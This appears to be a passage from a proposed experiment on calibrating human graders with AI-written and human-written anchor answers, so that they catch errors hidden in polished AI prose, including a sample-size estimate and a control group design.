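The 5-point gap that remains after training on AI anchors suggests that errors in AI answers are somewhat harder to find anyway, perhaps because they are easy to miss in smooth prose. The other 10 points are the effect of training on human work. Comparing the gaps also accounts for the possibility that one set of anchors makes graders more careful with every answer.

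The AI-written anchors would have to include polished answers with low scores. If every polished anchor had a high score, graders would learn to trust polish, as they might from human-written anchors. Some answers should also be free of errors, so that researchers can tell whether graders have become better at finding mistakes or are just marking more answers wrong.

By the usual sample-size formula, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the gaps would need about 740 opportunities to catch an error in each of the four combinations of training and author, or nearly 3,000 in total. With three errors in each answer, that would mean grading at least about 1,000 answers.

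AI anchors could help graders either by making them trust polish less or by showing them where AI tends to go wrong. A third group of graders, trained only on human anchors that include polished wrong answers and clumsy right ones, could help separate these explanations. If this group missed as few errors in AI answers as the group trained on AI anchors, examiners could fix the problem by choosing human anchors more carefully, and wouldn't need a new set for each new model.
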